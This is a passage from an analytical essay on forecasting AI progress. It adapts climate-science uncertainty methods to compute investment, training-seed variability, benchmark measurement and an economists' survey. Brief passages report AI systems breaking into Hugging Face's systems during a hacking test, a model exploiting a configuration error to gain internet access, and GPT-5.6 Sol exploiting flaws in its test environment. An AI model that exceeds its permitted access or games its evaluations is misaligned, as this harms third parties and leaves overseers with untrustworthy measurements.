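|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $1.16 billion | $16.29 billion | 14x |
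| Compute and infrastructure | $2.33 billion | $8.95 billion | 3.8x |

Revenue was half of the compute bill in the first period and nearly twice the bill a year later. Most of the revenue comes from businesses that pay by use, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO* (2026), so it probably tracks the models' usefulness fairly closely.

Revenue did not pay for the earlier growth. In 2025 Anthropic made an operating loss of $8.06 billion on revenue of $4.59 billion and needed investors' money to keep expanding. But investors also respond to AI progress, or at least to the progress they expect. Amazon has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic and Google has committed up to $40 billion, and both sell it computing capacity.

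Anthropic's orders have grown with its revenue. Its minimum purchase commitments rose from about $55 billion at the end of 2025 to about $265.6 billion six months later. It has since signed new minimum commitments of about $245 billion, including leases.

These orders take time to affect the compute path. Anthropic buys capacity 12–18 months ahead, and according to its filing, its available compute did not fluctuate with demand in the same period. When demand surged, revenue per dollar of compute rose instead, from $0.40 in early 2025 to $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026. Much of the later path is also fixed. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026) cites a Reuters report that about 80% of Anthropic's planned spending of at least $518 billion either can't be cancelled or is owed regardless of use. An exception is a deal with SpaceXAI worth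 up to $120.5 billion, which either side can end on 90 days' notice from early 2027.

A forecaster could therefore treat Anthropic's compute over the next year as nearly fixed. Compute still depends on earlier progress, though. Capacity that arrives in 2027 reflects Anthropic's 2026 expectations of what its models would earn, which it based partly on how fast they were improving.

The largest technology companies show a weaker version of the same pattern. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, puts the combined capital spending of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta at over $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier. (Understanding AI's figure of 118% includes Oracle, but Oracle alone can't explain the gap, so the two counts must define capital spending differently.) The four companies' combined plans for 2026 rose from at least $640 billion in January to $720–740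 billion in October. Demand was also strong, as sales at Microsoft's cloud division, Azure, grew 48% over the year to the third quarter and Google's cloud sales more than doubled.

But advertising and retail pay for much of this spending. *Big tech's $750 billion AI bet faces strain with slowing core growth* (Love and Soper, 2026) reports that growth in these businesses is slowing and that investors are losing patience. Alphabet, which owns Google, lost nearly $500 billion in market value in one day in late October. It had just confirmed plans to spend up to $205 billion in 2026, so any effect of the fall on its spending would appear in later plans. Microsoft lowered its 2026 plan by $5 billion because outside suppliers were delivering capacity late. Some changes in the compute path therefore have little to do with how well AI is doing, and the objection is too strong if it treats investment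 as only a response to AI progress.

### Incidents that stop training

Progress can also reduce the compute used for training. In July 2026, during a test of their hacking skills, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning, or training with rewards, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published that August, attributes the slowdown mainly to the incident and to early evidence that its forthcoming model Astra might have reached the company's critical threshold for hacking ability. OpenAI held back its largest planned training run for longer and restarted it on 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026).

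A second pause followed in September, after a research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access. During the pause, OpenAI tightened security and barred internet access, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). It resumed training on 1 October, after 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

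The direct loss was small. The two pauses lasted 25 days in total, so OpenAI would have lost about 7% of a year's training even if everything had stopped, and it says the first pause did not halt all research. The new safeguards could have a more lasting effect. OpenAI estimates that monitoring a model's activity takes roughly 20% as much compute as the activity itself. If that applied to all of OpenAI's compute, which it doesn't, the loss would equal about two months of growth at 3x a year.

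The pauses matter more as evidence of how OpenAI reacts to progress. It has committed to slowing or stopping development whenever it finds the risk unacceptable, so a forecaster who expects capabilities to grow quickly should also expect more pauses. Two short pauses at one company are weak evidence of how long later ones would last.

A better response to compute leads to more compute through its effect on revenue, but to less training through its effect on incidents.

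### Shares that depend on the order of counting

Either feedback undermines the partition of variance, which assumes independent sources. Let D be the difference between actual and expected progress, and write it as

D = s + r

where s is the part due to compute and r the part due to the response. Suppose that each is either +1 or −1 with equal probability, so each has a variance of 1. If they are independent, the total variance is 2 and each source contributes half.

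Now suppose that good returns attract investment, and that the correlation between s and r is 0.5. The two then have the same sign three quarters of the time:

| Compute | Response | D | Probability if independent | Probability with correlation 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | Good | +2 | 25% | 37.5% |
| High | Poor | 0 | 25% | 12.5% |
| Low | Good | 0 | 25% | 12.5% |
| Low | Poor | −2 | 25% | 37.5% |

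The total variance is now 3, because the covariance counts twice:

Var(D) = Var(s) + Var(r) + 2 Cov(s, r) = 1 + 1 + 2 × 0.5 = 3

A forecaster who runs every response model on every compute path and weights all the combinations equally would get a total uncertainty of 2, which is a third too low.

Another problem is that each source's share of the variance depends on which one the forecaster learns first. A forecaster who learns that compute is high expects r to be +0.5, and therefore expects D to be 1.5. If compute is low, the expected value of D is −1.5. The variance of these two expectations is 1.5² = 2.25, so compute is credited with 75% of the total variance and the response with the remaining 25%. A forecaster who learns the response first would, by the same arithmetic, credit 75% to the response and 25% to compute. Both splits are valid, because each assigns everything the two sources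 share to whichever comes first.

The order can even determine which source gets the larger share. If the response had a variance of 4 and everything else stayed the same, the total would be 7. Compute's share would then be 57% if it were counted first and 11% if the response were counted first.

One partial fix is to calculate the shares in every possible order and average them. These averages are called Shapley shares, after the mathematician Lloyd Shapley, who devised the rule for dividing the gains from cooperation. In the original example, the shares are 50% each. In the example with unequal variances, they are 34% for compute and 66% for the response. Shapley shares always add up to 100% and don't depend on choosing an order.

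Shapley shares don't show whether the feedback increases or reduces total uncertainty. Suppose that pauses outweigh revenue, so that the correlation is −0.5 instead. The total variance in the original example falls to 1, because high compute tends to come with a poor response, but the Shapley shares are still 50% each. Forecasters should therefore publish the covariance too, although it would be hard to estimate from only a few years of data.

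### Observing high compute and setting it by policy

In the same example, a conditional forecast could answer two different questions. One is what to expect after observing high compute. High compute is evidence that returns are good, so the chance of a good response rises from 50% to 75%, and the expected value of D is 1.5.

The other forecast assumes that a government sets compute high by policy, whatever the returns. The policy provides no evidence about returns, so the chance of a good response stays at 50% and the expected value of D is only 1. In computer scientist Judea Pearl's notation, the first forecast is P(D | s) and the second is P(D | do(s)).

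| | Chance of a good response | Expected D | Remaining variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observing high compute | 75% | 1.5 | 0.75 |
| Setting compute high | 50% | 1.0 | 1.0 |

A climate-style conditional projection answers the second question, because the modeller imposes the path of compute. A respondent to an ordinary survey will probably answer the first. Asked how far AI will have come if the leading developer's compute less than doubles in 2027, a sensible respondent would wonder why compute grew so slowly. Investors might have left because new models disappointed them, which would also suggest that AI progress responds less to compute. A disruption of chip production in Taiwan would slow compute growth just as much, but it would not be evidence of how well the models were doing.

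Officials need the second answer if they want to know whether a decision would change the outcome, which is what Sarma and colleagues recommend asking. The survey question therefore has to state the cause of the slowdown, such as a legal cap on training runs, as well as its size. Respondents still have to consider how developers would react, since a company that can't buy more chips may put more effort into algorithms.

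Analysts can mix up the two questions in the same way when they use historical data. If developers with better methods attract more money, a comparison between developers would include some of the benefit of the methods in the estimated effect of compute. In the example, the comparison would show a gain of 1.5 for each unit of compute when the true effect is 1. Comparing models of different sizes within one family, as Whitfill and colleagues did with Llama, mostly avoids this problem, because Meta didn't give the larger models more compute as a reward for doing well.

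### GATE, a model that determines investment itself

Forecasters can also stop treating investment as an input. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) describes a model of the world economy that works out how much to invest in AI. It has three modules:

- The AI development module turns investment in chips, hardware research and software research into effective compute.
- The automation module turns effective compute into automated work. More training compute increases the share of tasks that AI can do, and more compute for running models increases the number of "digital workers" that do them.
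- The macroeconomic module combines human workers, digital workers and other capital to produce output, part of which goes back into AI.

An imaginary planner decides how much output people consume and how much goes into each type of investment. The planner's aim is to maximise the value of consumption over time, with future consumption discounted. The stock of computing hardware, Q, then changes according to

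dQ/dt = I × H − δ × Q

where I is effective investment in chips, H is the computing power that a dollar buys, and δ is the rate at which hardware wears out or becomes obsolete. In a climate-style scenario, the designers would write down investment for every year. In *GATE* the planner chooses it, and invests more when extra compute would automate valuable work.

The planner can't expand without limit, because fast expansion costs more. For ordinary capital, adding an amount i to a stock K costs i + a × i² / 2K, where a is a friction parameter measured in years. If a is one year, expanding the stock by 10% within a year costs 5% extra, and doubling it costs 50% extra. Similar frictions apply to compute.

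Users still set many inputs, including how easily tasks can substitute for one another, the returns to research, the strength of frictions, the limit on hardware efficiency and the effective compute needed for full automation. The human workforce grows at a given rate, and the model includes no productivity growth unrelated to AI. A scenario in GATE is therefore a set of parameters, and the compute path is one of the results. If a user lowers the compute needed for full automation, the response improves, and the planner's investment generally changes too. The model thus generates a relationship between s and r, which was an assumption in the simple example.

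In an optional extension, the planner is uncertain about how far automation can go and considers several curves that link compute to the share of automated tasks. The curves coincide at first, but only one reaches full automation, and the rest level off earlier. For example, there might be four equally likely curves, with limits of 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of tasks. Once automation passes 25%, the planner rules out the first curve, and the probability of full automation rises from 25% to 33%. It rises to 50% when automation passes 50%, and to 100% when automation passes 75%. An outsider who saw the planner's spending jump at one of these points could infer that automation had just gone further than some people thought possible.

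In the extension, the true curve always reaches full automation, so the planner may be too cautious about automation but never too hopeful. The extension therefore can't represent a boom that ends in disappointment. Epoch AI also warns that the basic model probably overstates research investment, because the planner counts benefits that a real company would lose to its rivals, and Epoch AI offers an adjustment for this. The equations for compute include feedback from revenue but not from pauses, because they have no term for an incident that halts training.

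GATE also allows the climate method. Its development module can run on its own, so a user can impose any investment path and see how much effective compute follows. The full model would show whether anyone would have had reason to make that investment.

### How climate science handles the same problem

Emissions also respond to climate damage and to the policies it prompts. The CMIP7 scenarios leave this damage out, so Van Vuuren and colleagues call them plausible only on the assumption that none occurs. They acknowledge that this assumption matters most for high-warming scenarios, where the damage would be greatest.

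AI forecasters can make the same choice. A conditional projection only requires the forecaster to hold a compute path fixed while varying the response, even if that path depends on AI progress. The objection therefore doesn't make conditional projections meaningless, but it is a bigger problem for variance shares, which depend on how often each path and each response occur together.

Feedback also seems to be much faster in AI than in climate. Different emissions paths lead to nearly the same warming for decades, so a response to observed warming has little time to alter emissions before mid-century. By contrast, Anthropic's purchase commitments grew almost fivefold in six months. An AI forecaster who holds the investment path fixed for five years may be ignoring several rounds of feedback.

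Climate scientists also have to decide where the scenario ends and the response begins, and CMIP7 moves that boundary. In earlier phases, the scenario runs used a prescribed concentration of carbon dioxide in the air. But the concentration depends on how much carbon the land and oceans absorb, which itself changes as the planet warms. Prescribing it hid the differences between climate models on this point. In most CMIP7 runs, each model will calculate the concentration from the emissions, so the feedback and its uncertainty become part of the response. Van Vuuren and colleagues expect that the range of results may widen. (Methane and the other long-lived greenhouse gases keep prescribed concentrations in the core runs.)

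They also ask modelling groups to run at least one scenario both ways. If the response variance were 0.20 with prescribed concentrations and 0.26 with emissions, for instance, the carbon cycle would account for the extra 0.06. The increase would come from counting more of the existing uncertainty as response uncertainty, not from knowing less about the climate.

### Paths in dollars, chips or training operations

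AI forecasters face a similar choice of boundary, because money buys chips and chips carry out the operations that train a model. They can specify a path at any of these stages, and everything after it belongs to the response:

| Path specified in | What the response still includes |
|---|---|
| Dollars | Chip prices and supply, build times, the share of chips used for training, pauses, algorithms |
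| Chips | The share used for training, how efficiently the chips run, pauses, algorithms |
| Training operations | Algorithms, and the capability that results from a given amount of effective compute |

Converting dollars to chips adds a good deal of uncertainty. In *Compute Forecast*, a supplement to the scenario *AI 2027*, Dean (2025) estimates that in 2024 Google spent about $22,000 on AI servers for each H100-equivalent (the computing power of one Nvidia H100) it gained, while Microsoft spent about $39,000. The same budget would therefore have bought Google nearly 1.8 times as much computing power as Microsoft, a difference equal to about five months of growth at 4x a year.

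Converting chips into training operations requires more assumptions. One million H100-equivalents could perform about 10²¹ operations a second. If a developer uses 20% of them for training runs, as Dean projects for the leading company in 2027, and those chips run at 40% of their maximum speed, they perform about 2.5 × 10²⁷ training operations a year. Doubling the share used for training would double that number without adding chips. A 25-day halt to all training would cut it by 7% but would not change a path specified in dollars or chips.

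A path specified in operations leaves the least to the response, but it also depends more on AI progress. Dean considers his forecasts of chip production and distribution relatively independent of the AI 2027 story, while his forecasts of how companies use the chips depend far more on the story's rapid gains in capability. Even the chip forecasts include some feedback from AI progress. He expects growth to follow demand from developers with tens of billions of dollars in revenue, and he lowers Meta's share of the world's compute because its AI revenue lags.

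Since every stage involves some feedback, the choice of stage should depend on the decision that the forecast is for. Investors deciding how much to spend need a path in dollars, officials considering export controls on chips need one in chips, and those considering a legal limit on the size of training runs need one in operations. Forecasters could also copy the CMIP7 comparison by running one scenario twice, once from dollars and once from the matching number of operations. The difference in spread would show how much of the response uncertainty comes from turning money into training rather than from what the training achieves.

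## What counts as irreducible variability in AI progress

Even if forecasters agreed on a compute path and on how capability responds to it, AI progress could still vary. A large training run might go wrong, or the team that would have found a better method might spend the year on something else. Climate modellers estimate the equivalent, called internal variability, by rerunning the same model. Nobody can rerun AI development, so forecasters have to work from what they can observe.

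Chance affects each training run and the timing of discoveries and releases. Measurement error also makes the record of AI progress irregular, but it isn't internal variability.

### Training the same language model again

A developer starts training by setting the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, to random values, and also shuffles the training text. A number called the seed determines both the starting values and the order of the text. Retraining with only the seed changed is the closest counterpart to a repeated climate run.

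*The Butterfly Effect* (Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues, 2025) found that even extremely small changes early in training make otherwise identical runs diverge. This sensitivity fades quickly as training continues, whereas the atmosphere stays chaotic.

*Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) compares the two random ingredients in models with 300 million parameters, using five runs for each case. The standard deviation of the final loss was 0.0076 when only the starting values changed, 0.0072 when only the order of the text changed, and 0.0082 when both did. If the two effects were independent, their variances would add up and the last figure would be about 0.0105. Instead, either change alone produced nearly the whole spread, as one would expect in a chaotic system. (Five runs are few, though, and give a standard deviation only to within about a third.)

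Training runs can follow different paths and still produce equally capable models. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) compared ten runs at each of five model sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Accuracy on multiple-choice tests was mostly consistent within each size. Only two of the 50 runs ended more than two standard deviations from the average for their size, and in both the training loss had suddenly spiked. Both were among the ten runs at the largest size, which may mean that larger models are less stable. But with only two failures in ten runs, the true failure rate at that size could be anywhere from about 3% to 56%.

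Even when their scores were similar, models with different seeds agreed only moderately on individual questions, about halfway between chance and perfect agreement. Forecasts of a particular skill are therefore more subject to chance than forecasts of an average score.

### Runs that split into two groups

Sometimes the runs split into two groups instead of scattering around an average. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small models to add long numbers, with 200 seeds at each size. At many sizes, some runs could add numbers longer than any in their training data, and the others mostly failed. The share of successful runs rose gradually with size, but the most common result jumped abruptly from failure to success. A researcher with one run per size could have seen either a sudden breakthrough or steady improvement, depending on the seed.

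Repeating the full training of larger models would have cost too much, so Zhao and colleagues took two existing Qwen2.5 models (0.5 billion and 1.5 billion parameters), reset their final layers at random and trained them further. They did this 80 times for each mixture of data, then tested the models on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing scores 25%.

| Model | Exam questions as a share of training data | Accuracy across 80 seeds |
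|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 5% | Mostly near 0% |
| 0.5 billion | 10% | One group near 0%, another at 25% or more |
| 0.5 billion | Over 20% | All around 25% or higher |
| 1.5 billion | 10% | All around 25% or higher |

Models that scored near zero hadn't learned to answer in the required format, so the split reflected differences in following instructions more than differences in knowledge. The runs also shared most of their earlier training, and full retraining might give a different spread.

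Larger models don't always give more uniform results. When Zhao and colleagues taught small models to turn statements into questions, three-layer models clustered around 70% accuracy on the hardest test, while most six-layer models scored 100% and some scored 0%. In the MMLU experiment, the general training loss formed a single smooth group across seeds, so a developer who watched only the loss would have missed the split in results.

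If a model acquires a skill completely with probability p and otherwise not at all, the standard deviation of its score on that skill is √(p(1 − p)). This is 50 percentage points when p is 0.5, 30 when p is 0.9 and 10 when p is 0.99, so chance matters most while a skill is just becoming learnable. A test of 100 such skills, each independent and with p at 0.5, would have a standard deviation of only 5 points. Scores on broad benchmarks can therefore improve smoothly even if individual skills are acquired abruptly.

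The point in a run when a skill appears can also be random. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) uses checkpoints from the PolyPythias runs and reports that some skills appear abruptly, at a random point in training. A skill missing from one run may therefore appear with more training.

### Why small models may mislead

Evidence becomes scarcer as models grow. Allen-Zhu (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, reports that randomness can change accuracy by 2–4% in models with 1.3 billion parameters, enough to hide the benefit of many design changes. *Do Orthogonality Constraints Help Language-Model Training Beyond Sphere Optimization?* (2026) uses three seeds for most of its models, which have up to 3.1 billion parameters, and calls repeating runs with different seeds uncommon. One run diverged in a set of three at 1.3 billion parameters.

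Ordinary training can fail more often than that. In *Through the Looking Glass* (2026), five of eight seeds reached a perplexity (a measure of error in predicting text) between 19.0 and 19.7, but the others ended at 21.6, 24.4 and 39.5. In *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026), by contrast, the average test score varied by only 0.5 points across three seeds, although the score on one grammar test varied by 1.6.

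Current AI systems also go through reinforcement learning, where estimates of the spread differ about tenfold. The standard deviation between seeds was 0.7–1.0 points for models with 7 billion parameters and at most 0.5 points for models with 32 billion, according to *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026). *What Broke & Why* (2026) puts it at about 5 points. Its figures for how many seeds a researcher needs to confirm a gain match the usual formula

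n ≈ 15.7 × σ² / δ²

where σ is the standard deviation between seeds and δ is the gain. With σ at 5 points, a 5-point gain takes 16 seeds and a 2-point gain takes about 99. With σ at 0.5 points, a 2-point gain would take only one or two.

None of these numbers can safely be applied to the most advanced models. The largest PolyPythias models each took roughly 7 × 10²⁰ training operations, less than 1/100,000 of the 10²⁶ threshold in Epoch AI's projections. A company that spends far more on a run can watch it closely and return to an earlier checkpoint if the loss spikes, so bad luck may delay the model rather than make it less capable. The best available model is also the best of several companies' attempts. If five companies had equally good methods and independent, normally distributed luck, the best result would vary about two thirds as much as a single company's result. However, the most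 advanced models are the ones acquiring skills that have only just become learnable, and in small models the split was widest for such skills.

*Signal and Noise* (2025) proposes estimating the spread from the variation among the last few checkpoints of a single run, because repeating large runs is too expensive. This gives a rough gauge of noise, but *What Broke & Why* warns that it can't replace the spread between independent runs.

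Suppose luck within a training run made a model perform as if it had 20% more effective compute. With Whitfill and colleagues' elasticity of 0.454, its time horizon would be about 9% longer, which is two weeks of progress if the horizon doubles every four months. Such luck would have to be much larger to matter for a forecast several years ahead.

### Chance in discoveries and releases

The timing of discoveries could matter more. A scenario cannot specify when a new training method will be discovered. Response uncertainty includes how often such methods appear and how much they add to progress. Even a forecaster who knew both would not know when the next one would arrive, and this remaining uncertainty is internal variability.

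One reply is that the field produces many improvements, large and small, which average out into a smooth trend. This can be made precise. Suppose that researchers make n equal improvements a year on average, independently and at random times. Over T years the expected number is nT, and the variance of the number is also nT. The standard deviation as a share of expected progress is therefore

√(nT) / nT = 1 / √(nT)

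The table applies this to five years of algorithmic progress at an average of 3x a year, with the same elasticity of 0.454.

| Improvements a year | Standard deviation as a share of progress | Effect of one standard deviation on the time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 3.1x |
| 5 | 20% | 1.6x |
| 20 | 10% | 1.3x |

Averaging works much less well if a few discoveries are far bigger than the rest. Suppose that half of expected progress comes from 20 small improvements a year and the other half from one kind of large breakthrough that happens once every five years on average. The standard deviation of progress over five years is then about 50% of the expected amount. The breakthrough accounts for 99% of the variance, so counting improvements would make progress look more predictable than it is.

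However, breakthroughs may be less random than this calculation assumes. Reasoning models, for example, didn't surprise many researchers. If one team had missed the method, another would probably have found it soon, so a rerun of history might shift the discovery by months rather than prevent it.

The historical trend over several years fits the smooth view. For models released between early 2019 and March 2025, an exponential curve fits the time horizon much better than a linear or hyperbolic one, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. But a good fit over six years doesn't rule out large departures lasting a few months, and METR's measurements are coarse enough that they would hide many jumps. A forum post, *You’re gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*, points out that METR's intervals for GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet overlap substantially, even though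 the models came out 15 months apart and the newer one was clearly more capable.

Some observers think they have seen a jump in AI progress. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* estimated that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had a time horizon of 87 hours, compared with about 12 for Claude Opus 4.6. METR's interval for an early version of Mythos Preview was 8.5 to 55 hours. That range excludes 87 hours but includes Opus 4.6's 12 hours, so METR's measurement can't show whether there was a jump.

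The timing of releases adds a smaller source of random variation. If a new leading model comes out every three months and the trend doubles every four, the public record rises by about 1.7x at each release and stays flat in between. A forecast can miss by up to three months only because its target date falls just before a release. This error is no larger for 2032 than for 2027. The effects of chance in discoveries accumulate, however, so their variance grows in proportion to the number of years ahead. Hawkins and Sutton's assumption that internal variability stays constant would therefore suit releases but not discoveries.

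### Errors in measuring capability

METR's interval for Mythos Preview covers about 2.7 doublings, or 11 months of progress at four months per doubling. This width mostly reflects the limits of the test suite, which has too few long tasks for METR to consider measurements above 16 hours reliable.

METR gives each model about 230 tasks and fits a curve to the results:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

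Here t is the time the task takes a skilled person, h is the model's 50% time horizon and β controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The fitted horizon can fall even when a model's results improve. When a METR researcher replaced all of Opus 4.6's results on tasks under 15 minutes with successes, its horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. A few failures on these easy tasks had flattened the curve, and without them it was steeper and crossed 50% at a shorter task length.

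In March, METR (2026) lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% after correcting a mistake in the fitting method. Older models changed less, so the correction altered the slope of the trend as well as its level. The researcher who explained the correction considers the choice of tasks the largest source of error, often a factor of two in either direction. Leaving out the publicly available tasks reduces Opus 4.6's horizon by 40%, mainly because the model did well on a handful of them. Errors in the human completion times may also inflate recent results. Correcting them might cut the horizon by 30%, though the researcher can't rule out anything from 0% to 60%.

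A model's behaviour during the test can matter even more. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol exploited flaws in the test environment more often than any public model that METR had tested in the same way. In June, METR (2026) published three estimates of its time horizon:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5–40 hours |
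| Leave out | 71 hours | 13–11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The highest figure is at least 24 times the lowest, which amounts to about a year and a half of progress at four months per doubling. METR doesn't regard any of the three as robust. In January, before these results, one of the original time-horizon paper's main authors wrote for METR (2026) that they thought many people overstated the precision of the measurements.

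The software that connects a model to a test, often called a harness, can make a similar difference. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games whose rules the AI system must work out. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) reported that GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3% when the harness kept the model's earlier reasoning and summarised long histories instead of cutting them off.

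ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model's best score was 62.7% with a standard harness and 99.9% with one that uses memory features OpenAI designed. At low reasoning effort, the scores were 17.5% and 98.0%. ARC Prize wants a common interface so that it can compare models from different companies, while OpenAI prefers settings that match how people use its products. Both preferences are reasonable, but the two harnesses measure different things. Repeating the tests would not close the gap between the scores, so a forecast of an ARC-AGI-3 score has to state the harness.

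Analysts can easily mistake measurement error for internal variability, because both make models scatter around a trend. Suppose the logarithm of the time horizon scatters with a standard deviation of 0.5, and independent measurement errors have a standard deviation of 0.4. That leaves a variance of 0.5² − 0.4² = 0.09 for chance in AI development, or a standard deviation of 0.3. This subtraction doesn't correct for errors that affect all models equally, since those shift the whole trend without adding scatter.

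### What better evidence could reduce

Measurement error is the easiest part to reduce. When METR (2026) enlarged its suite from 170 to 228 tasks in January, the upper limit for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 to 2.3 times the central estimate. Adding a third more tasks would normally help less, but METR also doubled the number of tasks that take eight hours or more, which probably explains the difference. However, it had measured human times for only five of those 31 long tasks, and they are now too easy for the newest models. Better tests can therefore make estimates for older models more precise while the newest models remain hard to measure.

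Training with more random seeds would show how much results vary by chance, but it wouldn't remove that variation from the next run. A developer could reduce it by training several copies and keeping the best, but this would use compute that could have gone into one larger model.

Evidence can reduce uncertainty about the rate of discoveries. Suppose a forecaster considers two or four discoveries a year equally likely. The expected number over five years is then either 10 or 20, which gives a response variance of 5² = 25. Random timing adds a variance of 10 in one case and 20 in the other, or 15 on average. A longer record of discoveries could eventually eliminate the response variance, which is five eighths of the total, but not the variance from random timing.

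Some AI progress looks random to outsiders only because companies keep it secret. Staff at an AI company may know for months that a new method works before the public sees a model trained with it. Disclosure would improve forecasts for those months, much as knowing the current state of the atmosphere improves a weather forecast, but it wouldn't help anyone predict when an undiscovered method will be found.

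## Which source of uncertainty is largest

Climate scientists can rank their sources of uncertainty because they divide the variance of a single outcome among those sources. The closest counterpart for AI is probably *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026), a survey in which economists and others forecast US growth, employment and inequality under three AI scenarios. The choice of scenario explained only about 5% of the variance in economists' forecasts of GDP growth. But these scenarios describe how capable AI becomes, not how much compute developers buy. If scenarios are defined by compute paths instead, their share of the variance can be anything from zero to well over half.

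### A survey with three levels of AI capability

The survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026. The sample had 69 economists, 52 AI experts from companies and policy research organisations, 38 superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts) and 401 members of the public. Respondents took eight hours on average. About 3% of the 4,866 experts who received an invitation finished the survey, so Karger and colleagues reweighted the economists' responses to match the experience and location of everyone they had invited.

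Each scenario describes what AI can do by 2030:

- Slow: AI is a capable assistant. It can handle half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person a day.
- Moderate: AI can do almost all freelance software jobs that take five days, and robo-taxis can drive anywhere people can.
- Rapid: AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks and can compress years of research into months or days.

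An ability counts only if AI can use it as cheaply and reliably as people do. The scenarios do not specify how widely businesses adopt AI.

On average, economists gave the slow scenario a probability of 38.6%, the moderate one 47.4% and the rapid one 14.0%. Their median forecasts for yearly GDP growth over the five years to 2030 were 2.0% in the slow scenario, 2.6% in the moderate one, 3.3% in the rapid one and 2.5% unconditionally. The survey therefore collected both parts of an unconditional forecast, the probability of each scenario and the outcome forecast under it.

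### Working out a range that nobody gave

To divide the variance, Karger and colleagues needed each respondent's range of outcomes in every scenario. They had asked for 10th and 90th percentiles only in the unconditional forecast and the rapid scenario. They therefore treated the slow and moderate scenarios as one and inferred its mean and variance from the other answers. For a respondent who gives the rapid scenario a probability p, the following must hold:

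V = p × [V(R) + (μ(R) − μ)²] + (1 − p) × [V(O) + (μ(O) − μ)²]

Here μ and V are the mean and variance of the unconditional forecast, R stands for the rapid scenario, and O stands for the other two combined.

In the economists' median answers, the unconditional range for GDP growth was 1.0% to 4.0%, which gives a variance of 1.37 if the distribution is normal. The range in the rapid scenario was 1.2% to 5.5%, which gives a variance of 2.81 on the same assumption, and the median was 0.8 points above the unconditional one. With a 14% probability, the rapid scenario contributes 0.14 × (2.81 + 0.8²), or 0.48, to the unconditional variance. The other two scenarios contribute the remaining 0.89.

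If a respondent with the same ranges gave the rapid scenario a 40% chance, that scenario alone would contribute 1.38. This is more than the total of 1.37, so the other scenarios would need a negative variance. Karger and colleagues call such answers incoherent and left them out of the partition. They report in the text that 11–21% of economists' answers were incoherent, but their appendix lists about 6–16%, depending on the question, and 7% for GDP growth in 2030. Among the public, the share for that question was 38%.

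Leaving these answers out may bias the result slightly. An answer is most likely to fail the test if it gives the rapid scenario a high probability and a growth rate far from the unconditional forecast. The calculation is therefore most likely to exclude the people who think the scenario matters most.

### What the variance consists of

Karger and colleagues then pooled the remaining answers and divided the total variance. One part is the uncertainty that each forecaster still has after learning the scenario. Another is disagreement between forecasters about what would happen in the same scenario. The rest comes from differences between the average outcomes of the scenarios. The economists' results were as follows:

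| Outcome | Each forecaster's own uncertainty, given the scenario | Disagreement, given the scenario | Between scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDP growth, 2030 | 78.7% | 16.1% | 5.1% |
| GDP growth, 2050 | 75.3% | 19.4% | 5.3% |
| Labour force participation, 2030 | 85.2% | 11.6% | 3.2% |
| Labour force participation, 2050 | 56.7% | 39.7% | 3.7% |
| Wealth share of the richest 10%, 2030 | 80.1% | 13.8% | 6.1% |
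| Wealth share of the richest 10%, 2050 | 79.0% | 19.0% | 1.9% |

Differences between scenarios account for at most 7% of the variance in any group's forecasts of any outcome. The makeup of the remaining variance differs more across outcomes and groups. In the AI experts' forecasts of labour force participation in 2050, for instance, disagreement among the experts within a given scenario makes up 62% of the variance. The scenarios stop at 2030, so it isn't surprising that they explain little of the variance in forecasts for 2050.

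The method could have shown that the scenarios were the largest source of uncertainty. In Karger and colleagues' hypothetical example with two forecasters, the scenarios account for 89% of the variance. The average growth rate in that example's rapid scenario is more than five percentage points higher than in the others.

The real gap is much smaller and can be calculated from the published shares. With two scenarios, the variance between them is p(1 − p)d², where p is the probability of the rapid scenario and d is the gap between the two scenarios' averages. For GDP growth in 2030, this variance is 5.1% of the total of 2.23, or 0.114. With p at 14%, d is about one percentage point. Even if economists had considered the rapid scenario as likely as not, the share between scenarios would have been only about 8%. The scenarios explain little of the variance because economists don't expect even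 very capable AI to change growth much by 2030.

Combining the slow and moderate scenarios also hides some of the variation. With the three median growth rates and the economists' average probabilities, the variance between scenarios would be about 0.19, still a small share of the total (between 8% and 9%).

### Whether forecasters disagree about AI or about economics

Cunningham (2025), in *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth*, compared 14 published forecasts of how much AI will add to yearly growth, which range from 0.07 to 30 percentage points. He concluded that "the disagreement is about the AI, not about the economics", meaning that forecasters differ mainly over how fast AI will improve. Karger and colleagues quote this conclusion but think their own survey shows the reverse, with forecasters differing mainly over how AI will affect the economy.

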